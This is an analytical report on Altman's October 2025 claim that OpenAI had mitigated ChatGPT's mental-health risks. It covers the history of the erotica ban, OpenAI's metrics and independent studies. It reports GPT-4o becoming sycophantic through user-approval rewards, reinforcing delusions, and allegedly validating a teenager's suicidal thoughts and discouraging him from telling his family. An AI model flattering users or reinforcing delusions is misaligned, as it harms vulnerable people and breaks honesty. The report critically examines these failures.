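# Sam Altman's October 2025 claim that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's mental-health risks

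## Why OpenAI restricted ChatGPT, and what Altman announced in October 2025

In the late summer of 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT more guarded with users in mental distress. On 14 October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it would relax the restrictions in most cases. He said that a warmer ChatGPT would follow within weeks, and that adults who verified their age could have erotica from December.

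The October post drew immediate objections for several reasons besides the erotica. Altman gave no figures, though ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. Seven weeks earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old had sued him and OpenAI over their son's suicide. The personality he promised to bring back also resembled that of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. Many users loved GPT-4o for its warmth, but critics blamed it for flattering people and validating whatever they believed.

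Altman also treated two separate kinds of restriction as one. OpenAI had banned adult content in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but its new caution about mental health began only in August 2025.

### The 2021 ban on adult content

In 2020 OpenAI sold access to its language model to outside developers, including the maker of Replika, an app in which users create an AI friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that OpenAI's staff saw many Replika users fall in love with their companions, and that sexual exchanges were common. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher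 at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees thought Replika was too risky a customer, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021, traces the ban to another customer. In a New York Times essay from later in October 2025, republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he recalled a text-based role-playing game whose stories kept turning into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. Players started some of these fantasies, and the model started others. Adler did not name the game, but his account fits AI Dungeon, the subject of Wired's *It Began as an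 AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). OpenAI had found the material in April 2021 with a new monitoring system and demanded immediate action from the game's maker. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," Altman said then. Adler wrote that more than 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd", a figure that probably comes from an analysis reported by Wired. A player who had found a security flaw searched 188,000 stories and found sexually explicit words in 31 percent of them. Because the search only looked for words, it is weak evidence of how many stories were harmful.

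Explaining the ban, Adler wrote, "Erotica itself wasn't the problem." His team worried about how intensely users attached themselves to chatbots, and about the danger of volatile sexual exchanges for people who were already struggling. OpenAI lacked the tools to manage erotica safely, so it held off on allowing it. The concern was about adults as much as children, so checking a user's age does not address it.

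By October 2025, OpenAI had already partly lifted the ban. In February it had revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Earlier in October, it had told developers that it planned to allow "mature apps" on its platform.

### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

The mental-health caution goes back to an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding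 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Because people often approve of answers that agree with them, the model learned to give such answers.

The company had a chance to stop the update. Engineers had built many candidate versions and tested the best few on a small share of users. Users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that this mattered a lot because the rate at which people returned had become an important measure at OpenAI. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI's release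 checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave the user results more weight than the team's impression and completed the release on 25 April, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

Users complained about the flattery straight away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the answer that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could also validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which it described as more balanced.

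That version, released in late March and known as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had conceded this on X, writing that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not roll back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the same problem until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August.

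Over those months some users spent many hours a day with ChatGPT and lost their hold on reality. An accountant in New York came to believe he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto believed he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Because these are only the cases reporters could find, they can't be used to calculate a rate or to tell how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI had no better number at the time. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, which makes any later claim of improvement harder to check.

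OpenAI had one earlier warning. In the autumn of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may be a result of these problems rather than their cause, but the finding still raises doubts about a release decision that relied on how often users came back.

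### Adam Raine, and the measures of August and September

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of discussing it with the chatbot, according to the complaint summarised in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and helped him conceal an earlier attempt. The Times reported that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. When he died, two weeks before the release of HH, the default was GG, the version of GPT-4o that the rollback at the end of April restored.

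Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman personally in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They argue that OpenAI could already detect and stop dangerous conversations, since it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to do so for self-harm.

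On the same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This weakness was especially dangerous because the people in the worst trouble were often those who talked to ChatGPT for hours.

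OpenAI had begun to tighten ChatGPT shortly before the suit, and went on through September:

- On 4 August it conceded, in OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), that GPT-4o had at times failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.
- Later in August GPT-5 became the default model. By OpenAI's own measure, it gave over 25 percent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.
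- On 2 September the company set out a 120-day plan in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). When its systems detected acute distress, they would pass the conversation to a slower "reasoning" model, which follows safety rules more consistently, whichever model the user had picked.
- On 29 September it launched parental controls, described in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and switch off features, and they receive an alert if human reviewers see signs of acute distress. OpenAI warned that a determined user could get around the protections.

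Altman gave the clearest statement of the thinking behind the October post in between, on 16 September, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He wrote that "Treat our adult users like adults" was the company's internal phrase for extending freedom as far as it could without causing harm. For example, ChatGPT should not flirt by default, but should do so if an adult asked. It would not flirt with teenagers even on request, and if a minor had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, or the authorities where harm was imminent. To separate the two groups, OpenAI was building an age-prediction system that estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18 and treats doubtful cases as minors. The scheme sorted people by age alone and made no separate provision for vulnerable adults, the group Adler's team had worried about in 2021.

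Many users disliked GPT-5, the safer model. They found it cold and mourned the AI friendships and romances they had built with GPT-4o, and nearly six thousand signed a petition to keep the old model. OpenAI soon restored access to GPT-4o, but some users then complained to Nolan that the company was moving their conversations to GPT-5 "without consent or notification". The switching was meant to protect people in distress, but users who did not think they were in distress felt that it ignored their choice of model.

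### The October post, sentence by sentence

*OpenAI Plans to Add Erotica to ChatGPT* (Romero, 2025) reproduces all six sentences of Altman's post. Altman began by saying that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful with mental health issues. He then acknowledged that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had no such problems, but said that the seriousness of the issue had justified the caution. These two sentences describe the previous two months and leave out that the ban on erotica was four years older and had other grounds.

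Altman argued in the third sentence that OpenAI could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. Each of these three claims could be true or false on its own.

Altman claimed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT's mental-health risks less severe, not that it had eliminated them. He did not say how much less severe they had become or since when. He also did not say whether ChatGPT's replies had improved or fewer users were coming to harm, and replies can improve without fewer users being harmed. He may have been referring to the October update, a version of GPT-5 meant to respond better to users in distress, which OpenAI had deployed eleven days earlier, but he did not mention it.

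He did not name the new tools either. Parental controls and the rerouting of sensitive conversations were already in place. Age prediction, which the plan for erotica depended on, was not. Two weeks before the post, OpenAI had written that it would be building the system "over the coming months". The lack of tools had been a reason for the ban in 2021, so the claim to have new ones was at least relevant, but the tools that OpenAI had described in most detail were for protecting teenagers.

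If ChatGPT had become safer because it was less warm and more restrictive, making it warm and permissive again would undo part of the improvement. Altman's conclusion that OpenAI could safely relax the restrictions follows only if the improvement came from something that would remain after the change, such as ChatGPT being better at recognising users in trouble.

In the post, Altman promised a new version within weeks that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o". It would talk in a very human-like way, use plenty of emoji or act like a friend, but only for users who wanted this, and "not because we are usage-maxxing". There was reason to doubt the last remark. That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked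 to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This shows that the company was concerned about usage, though it does not prove that the goal led to Altman's post.

In the last sentence of the announcement, Altman promised that in December, as OpenAI rolled out "age-gating more fully", it would allow "even more, like erotica for verified adults". The promise made headlines, and the setting soon became known as adult mode. The Decoder, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, later wrote that Altman had announced it without telling his staff.

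### The clarification and the first objections

Altman posted on X again the next day, 15 October. He wrote that he had not expected the line about erotica to cause such a stir, and that it was only one example of more freedom for adults. He said OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. Futurism's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on OpenAI’s Foray Into Smut* quoted him as saying that the company was "not loosening any policies related to mental health". Altman compared the plan to film age ratings and wrote that "we are not the elected moral police of the world".

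This is hard to reconcile with his post from the day before, in which he said that OpenAI had imposed the restrictions to protect mental health and would now relax them. The two statements are consistent if OpenAI planned to keep the strict rules only for people in crisis, and Altman did write that the company would treat users in mental health crises "very different from users who are not". That policy depends on telling the two groups apart. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* noted that he did not explain how OpenAI would do so, and people replying on X asked what counted as a crisis.

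Critics also recalled an August interview in which the video journalist Cleo Abram asked Altman for a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning the AI race. According to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*, he paused for a long time and then answered, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." He had just said that some things would "juice growth" in the short term but work against users' long-term interests. His October position was not strictly a reversal, since erotic text is not an animated companion. But in August he had described sexual content as a temptation that OpenAI was proud to resist, and two months later he presented it as a matter of respect for adults.

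The investor Mark Cuban criticized the age check in posts collected by Roytburg (2025) in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*. "This is going to backfire. Hard," he wrote. He argued that no parent would trust the check and that families would move their children to other chatbots. He feared that children would, without their parents' knowledge, form relationships with a chatbot that could lead anywhere, and he insisted that pornography was not his point.

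Other critics thought the plan was risky even with a perfect age check. Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group against pornography, said that such tools had documented harms to adults as well. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Anthropic's models, worried more about romantic relationships with an AI than about AI erotica, because such relationships would leave users vulnerable to the company that runs the AI. On that view, the friendlier personality, due within weeks and without an age check, deserved more scrutiny than the erotica planned for December.

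Adler challenged the word "mitigated". He wrote that Altman had provided "little evidence that those risks are gone" and that if OpenAI believed it was ready to bring back erotica, "it should prove it". Altman had claimed only that the risks were mitigated, but his October post contained no evidence for this weaker claim either.

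## The evidence OpenAI published, and whether it supports "mitigated"

OpenAI published evidence for Altman's claim on 27 October 2025, thirteen days after he made it and more than three weeks after the company deployed the October update on 3 October. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) presented the figures. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety documentation, came out the same day and reported scores from the company's standard safety tests.

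Altman may have seen these results before he posted, but nobody outside the company could check them for nearly two weeks afterward. They are good evidence that ChatGPT's replies to people in distress had improved, but much weaker evidence that fewer people were coming to harm. OpenAI also left out the numbers that would show how often ChatGPT still replied badly.

### How OpenAI changed the model

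The October update covered three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The company said it chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It did not address depression separately because its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases.

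OpenAI described a five-step method. It defines a type of harm, begins to measure it, asks outside experts to check its definitions and policies, changes the model and the product, and then measures again. Much of this work relies on what the company calls taxonomies, detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach.

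OpenAI used the guides both to train the model and to grade it. A high grade therefore shows that the model has learned OpenAI's idea of a good reply, which may not be the reply that helps most. In one published example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The new model answers that it is there to add to the good things people give, not to replace them, then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Casey Newton objected that this question draws an already attached user into further conversation by asking for a compliment.

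### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI reported three kinds of evidence on the quality of ChatGPT's replies, and they do not all share a baseline. It compared the October update with the 15 August version of GPT-5 in production traffic (real users' conversations) and in offline evaluations (tests on a fixed set of hard conversations). The clinicians compared the update with the older GPT-4o.

| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
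|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in non-compliant replies in production traffic, against August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | 39% (n=677) | 52% (n=630) | 42% (n=507) |
| Score in offline evaluations, August GPT-5 to October update | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

"Non-compliant" covers any reply that does not fully meet OpenAI's guides, so it can include dangerous answers as well as merely clumsy ones.

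The clinicians' ratings are the least favorable of these results. OpenAI said that the August GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October update then removed 65 percent of those that remained, only about a quarter of GPT-4o's poor replies should be left (0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.26). The clinicians' figure for psychosis and mania implies that 61 percent were left. The comparison is rough because the clinicians rated especially hard conversations, while the 65 percent comes from ordinary use. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a psychiatrist would see an improvement as large as the higher percentages.

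Clinicians also disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable, reaching the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable in mental health care, but it limits how precisely anyone can score a chatbot.

OpenAI also tested the weakness it had admitted in August, that safeguards can degrade in long conversations. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in a set of long conversations it had assembled because they were likely to make a model fail. The chart it published with this estimate covers conversations in which a user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. In a long conversation, refusing such a request is a narrower task than noticing that someone is losing touch with reality.

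### Who the prevalence figures count

The figures that drew the most attention were about users rather than ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15 percent show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent is 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025). The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. WIRED first published a combined number for suicidal intent and attachment, then replaced it with separate ones.

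These figures estimate how many people show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. The 1.2 million would include someone who was suicidal before opening the app, even if the conversation led them to call a friend. The estimates may miss someone who developed a grand delusion through using ChatGPT but whose messages look calm. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are ill. Platformer cited an estimate from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an advocacy group, that about one in eight young adults in the United States seriously considered suicide in 2024.

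Even a low rate of false alarms can also distort the estimates, because psychosis is so rare in these conversations. If 700 of a million users, or 0.07 percent, were psychotic or manic, a detector that caught 90 percent of them would find 630. If it also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users, it would add about 1,000 false alarms, and the apparent rate would more than double. OpenAI made the same point by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, and warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

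Hospital records offer a more direct count of harm. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a 2026 study of one large American health system, put the prevalence of psychosis worsened by AI at 0.013 percent, counting only patients with a recorded psychosis diagnosis. The study describes this as converging with OpenAI's estimates, but the resemblance means little because the study counted patients with a documented deterioration, while OpenAI estimated users or messages with possible symptoms. Doctors also have to ask about chatbots before they can record such a case, so the true figure is probably higher. The study's more useful finding is that these interactions were most common among patients in their first episode of psychosis, who may not yet know that they are ill.

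### Why the test scores exaggerate the improvement

The jump from 27 to 92 percent is the most impressive result OpenAI published, but it also requires the most careful interpretation. OpenAI disclosed that it built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models were not yet responding ideally. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it guarantees a low score for the old model.

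The effect can be large. Suppose a model fails a random 100 of 1,000 difficult prompts, and its maker collects those 100 into a test, on which the model scores 0 percent. A new model that also fails one prompt in ten at random would score 90 percent on that test, even though it is no better than the old one.

The effect on OpenAI's tests was probably smaller. The August model scored 27 percent on the mental-health test rather than zero, and failures are not pure chance, since a new model often fails on the same prompts as the one before it. But the addendum also gives results for self-harm tests that OpenAI already had when the August model came out. Scores on these rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent for conversations about intent, and from 80.5 to 89.0 percent for requests for instructions. Failures therefore fell by a little under half, compared with 90 and 95 percent on the two new tests.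 Part of that gap may be real, because OpenAI had worked on suicide for longer and had less left to fix, but the way it chose the new cases probably accounts for some of it.

The figures from production traffic avoid this problem because OpenAI did not choose those conversations for the old model's failures. But the 65 percent fall is a relative change, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people showing suicidal intent each week had received a non-compliant reply in August, a 65 percent fall would still leave 42,000 people a week receiving one. If the rate had been one in a hundred, 4,200 would remain. The published data fit both cases, and someone deciding whether to relax the safeguards would want to know which was closer to the truth.

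Even the absolute rate would describe only ChatGPT's behaviour. As WIRED noted, better answers don't show whether people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts seek help sooner or change what they do. OpenAI would need to follow users over time to find out, which is difficult and raises privacy concerns. Better replies probably do some good, but how much is unknown, particularly for someone who has already spent weeks being told that their delusion is true.

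### Adler's demand for proof

In a New York Times essay published the same week as the figures, Adler called them a small step but objected that OpenAI had omitted "historical comparisons that would show whether things have actually improved". He also asked for regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems.

His objection is a little too sweeping, because OpenAI did compare replies from August with replies from October. It did not give any earlier estimate of how many users were in distress, and it probably had none, since it had only recently begun to look for such signs. It also cautioned that, as its tools evolve, later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

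Even a fall in the number of distressed users wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI had mitigated the risks, because most distress has causes outside ChatGPT and the mix of users changes as the service grows. The most informative series would be the absolute rate of bad replies each month, going back to GPT-4o in the spring, when the worst reported cases occurred. OpenAI ran its new tests retrospectively on the August model, so it could perhaps have applied its current methods to a sample of older conversations too. Adler was right on the main point, that an outsider could not have confirmed from the published data that the problem was now small.

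The data also provide little evidence about the effects of relaxing the restrictions. OpenAI had measured GPT-5 in its cautious form, and none of the figures it published on 27 October came from a model with the warmer personality Altman was promising.

### Independent tests on delusions

Outside researchers had begun to test ChatGPT before the October update. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published by Shen and colleagues in JAMA Psychiatry in March 2026, tested three versions through the ChatGPT website on 28 and 29 August 2025. The researchers wrote 79 prompts that reflected symptoms of psychosis and 79 similar but neutral ones, and gave them all to GPT-5, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the 474 replies for appropriateness without knowing which version had produced each one.

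All three versions did much worse on the psychotic prompts. The odds of a less appropriate rating were about 9 times as high as for the neutral prompts with GPT-5, 14 times with GPT-4o and 43 times with the free version. These are odds ratios, so they do not mean that GPT-5 gave nine times as many bad replies. The margins of error are wide (4 to 21 for GPT-5, 6 to 37 for GPT-4o), and the study can't establish that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o. It did find GPT-5 better than the free version, which most people use. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, the press release for the study, said that people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the poor.

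The test predates the October update, so it is not evidence against that update. It does provide an independent baseline, showing that GPT-5 still handled psychotic messages badly three weeks after OpenAI introduced it as the safer model.

The best outside evidence that something changed in the following weeks is a Princeton study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, on themes such as mania and conspiracy theories, with another AI model playing a trusting, open-minded user. Half took place in ChatGPT itself, where research assistants pasted in every message by hand, and half through the API, the interface for software developers. Two research assistants marked good and bad behaviour in each reply and rated its strength from 1 to 3.

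In ChatGPT itself, the average score for bad behaviour fell from 7.4 per turn with GPT-4o to 2.3 with GPT-5, and the score for reinforcing delusions fell from 3.6 to 1.1. The two models referred users to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, and GPT-5 more as the conversation went on and the user got worse. Sycophancy fell only by about half, and GPT-5 still flattered the user more than it contradicted them. Its help could also be detached from reality. GPT-5 went along with one simulated user who claimed to be calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then arriving at hospital, even though the user was typing to it throughout.

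Kirgis and colleagues also compared their early-October API results with a mid-August test of the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, it showed more good than bad. OpenAI did not choose these prompts for their difficulty to its own models, so that kind of selection can't explain the reversal. The timing fits the October update, though a comparison of 14 API conversations cannot identify the cause. The reversal also shows how quickly a company can change a model without renaming it, and a later update could undo the gain in the same way. The researchers did not conclude that GPT-5 handled personal conversations acceptably.

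There is less evidence from real users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had involved delusions. GPT-4o accounted for 81 percent of the chats and GPT-5 for 12 percent. The GPT-5 chats still showed sycophancy and delusions, but the researchers had too little data to say whether GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o. They chose people who had already been through such spirals, so the logs cannot show how common the problem was among other users.

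### Independent tests on long conversations and early signs

Two teams that Hill and Valentino-DeVries consulted for the Times gave OpenAI more credit. In October, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at a Stanford University lab compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition rather than just recommending a hotline. She called some of its answers "truly beautifully done". However, it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

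The two groups described this weakness in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), published in November, which covered ChatGPT and three rival chatbots. The testers posed as teenagers, with parental controls switched on for ChatGPT. All four chatbots had become much better at answering a direct statement about suicide, but they did worse when symptoms emerged gradually. In one long exchange, a tester described hearing voices and a plainly imagined relationship with a celebrity. ChatGPT treated it as relationship trouble and offered calming exercises. The report rated chatbots "Unacceptable" as mental health support for teenagers.

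This finding is compatible with OpenAI's 95 percent figure for long conversations if that figure mainly reflects whether the model keeps refusing dangerous requests, whereas the testers examined whether it noticed an illness that nobody had named. Their report gives examples and judgments but no failure rates, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT missed the signs. Klein (2025) reports in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* that the testing took four months, so some of it may have come before the October update.

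The other team, at the MIT Media Lab, found a similar weakness on a much larger scale. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) turned 18 reported cases of harm involving chatbots into 2,160 scenarios, in which a simulated user moves from early distress to crisis. The team ran these on GPT-5 and three other models. A smaller version of GPT-5 judged whether each reply made further harm less likely, more likely or neither.

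GPT-5 was the best of the four by a wide margin, and 86.7 percent of its replies improved the situation. It did best on depression, at 95.4 percent, and worst on addiction to chatbots and similar dependence, at 71.6 percent. It handled obvious crises better than early ones. At the first stage of distress, 20.8 percent of its replies made matters worse, compared with 6.9 percent at the fourth. This is a concern for a product people use every day, because a good reply could do most to prevent a crisis at the early stage.

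The simulation has limits as a test of Altman's claim. It did not include GPT-4o, so it cannot show how much GPT-5 had improved on that model. The researchers ran the models without the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds. They also used user messages written in advance, so the simulated user could not calm down after a good reply or get worse after a bad one. GPT-5 wrote those messages and the scenarios, and a smaller version of it graded the replies, so the grading may have favoured GPT-5's style.

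## What became of the promised relaxation

OpenAI released a warmer ChatGPT within a month of the October post. It postponed the promised erotica twice, shelved it in March 2026, and has never released it. The warmer ChatGPT needed only a new model, but the erotica also required a reliable way to tell adults from children, which OpenAI did not have.

### The warmer model

On 12 November 2025, 29 days after Altman's post, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described the Instant version, the company's most-used model, as "now warmer" and said that users wanted an AI that was enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. Users could also pick from eight communication styles. The Decoder listed Friendly, Candid, Quirky and Cynical among them.

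Altman had promised that ChatGPT would act like a friend only for users who wanted it to. The selectable styles fit that promise, but the new default fit it less well, because GPT-5.1 Instant was warmer for everyone who used it, including people who had never asked for a friend and people who were unwell.

The release of GPT-5.1 was also the first chance to see whether the safety gains would hold in a model with a warmer personality. In the system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October update on offline mental-health tests, though still better than the August version of GPT-5. It also did somewhat worse on emotional reliance. These tests typically use very long conversations in which an older model has already behaved badly, so the new model has to avoid continuing that behavior.

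On balance this result favours Altman. If ChatGPT had become safer mainly by becoming colder, a warmer version should have lost most of the gain, but GPT-5.1 lost only a little on OpenAI's own mental-health tests. It was still a decline, sixteen days after OpenAI had published the October scores as evidence of progress. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the warmth caused the decline, because GPT-5.1 changed other things as well.

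### Whether OpenAI was "usage-maxxing"

Altman had written that the friendlier behaviour was not meant to increase usage. The main reason to doubt him is Nick Turley's "Code Orange" message, which was linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Turley also told employees OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". They date the message only to October, so it may have come before or after Altman's post.

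According to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Altman announced the erotica amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. He also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". She has a point, since a target for daily users doesn't measure time spent, and someone who asks for one recipe a day counts the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT all night.

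For the same reason, though, the number can't show whether the engagement is healthy. People who depend on ChatGPT also return every day, and the sycophantic update of April 2025 had done well on this kind of measure. OpenAI already had an estimate of how many users were emotionally attached to ChatGPT. If it had regularly published that estimate alongside its growth figures, outsiders could have seen whether the two were rising together.

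OpenAI almost certainly made ChatGPT warmer partly to increase usage. However, no published document shows that the 5 percent goal influenced GPT-5.1, and many users had asked for a warmer model.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after restoring it. In its 29 January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the paying subscribers who had asked for the model back had wanted more time to adapt and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm, and that with those improvements in place, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

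That percentage makes the remaining group sound smaller than it was. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time of Axios's March report, so 0.1 percent could be as many as 900,000 people. Only subscribers had the choice, so it is fairer to compare that figure with ChatGPT's 50 million consumer subscribers, of whom 900,000 would be just under 2 percent. This small minority probably included many of the people most attached to the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted that some of them had fought to get it back.

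OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it kept the model available to developers through the API. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release. Test results for one version therefore go out of date quickly, and a claim that ChatGPT is safe needs new evidence each time OpenAI replaces the model.

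### From "December" to "indefinitely"

In a May 2024 document, more than a year before Altman's post, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow "NSFW" material, which it said included erotica, in age-appropriate contexts. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said users should have "maximum control to the extent that it doesn't violate the law" or other people's rights. She also ruled out deepfakes and said the company was not trying to make AI porn.

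Altman's post added a date, which he seems to have chosen without much preparation. Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) cites several people who said the remark was unplanned and surprised the company's public relations team. The lack of warning frustrated some employees, according to the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. At the end of January it was still reporting progress towards a version of ChatGPT for adults. In early March it delayed the launch again without setting a new date. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, including ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time". On 26 March OpenAI said it had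 put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The Financial Times first reported the decision.

The version OpenAI was building was known internally as "Citron mode". It would have produced erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video, and a spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

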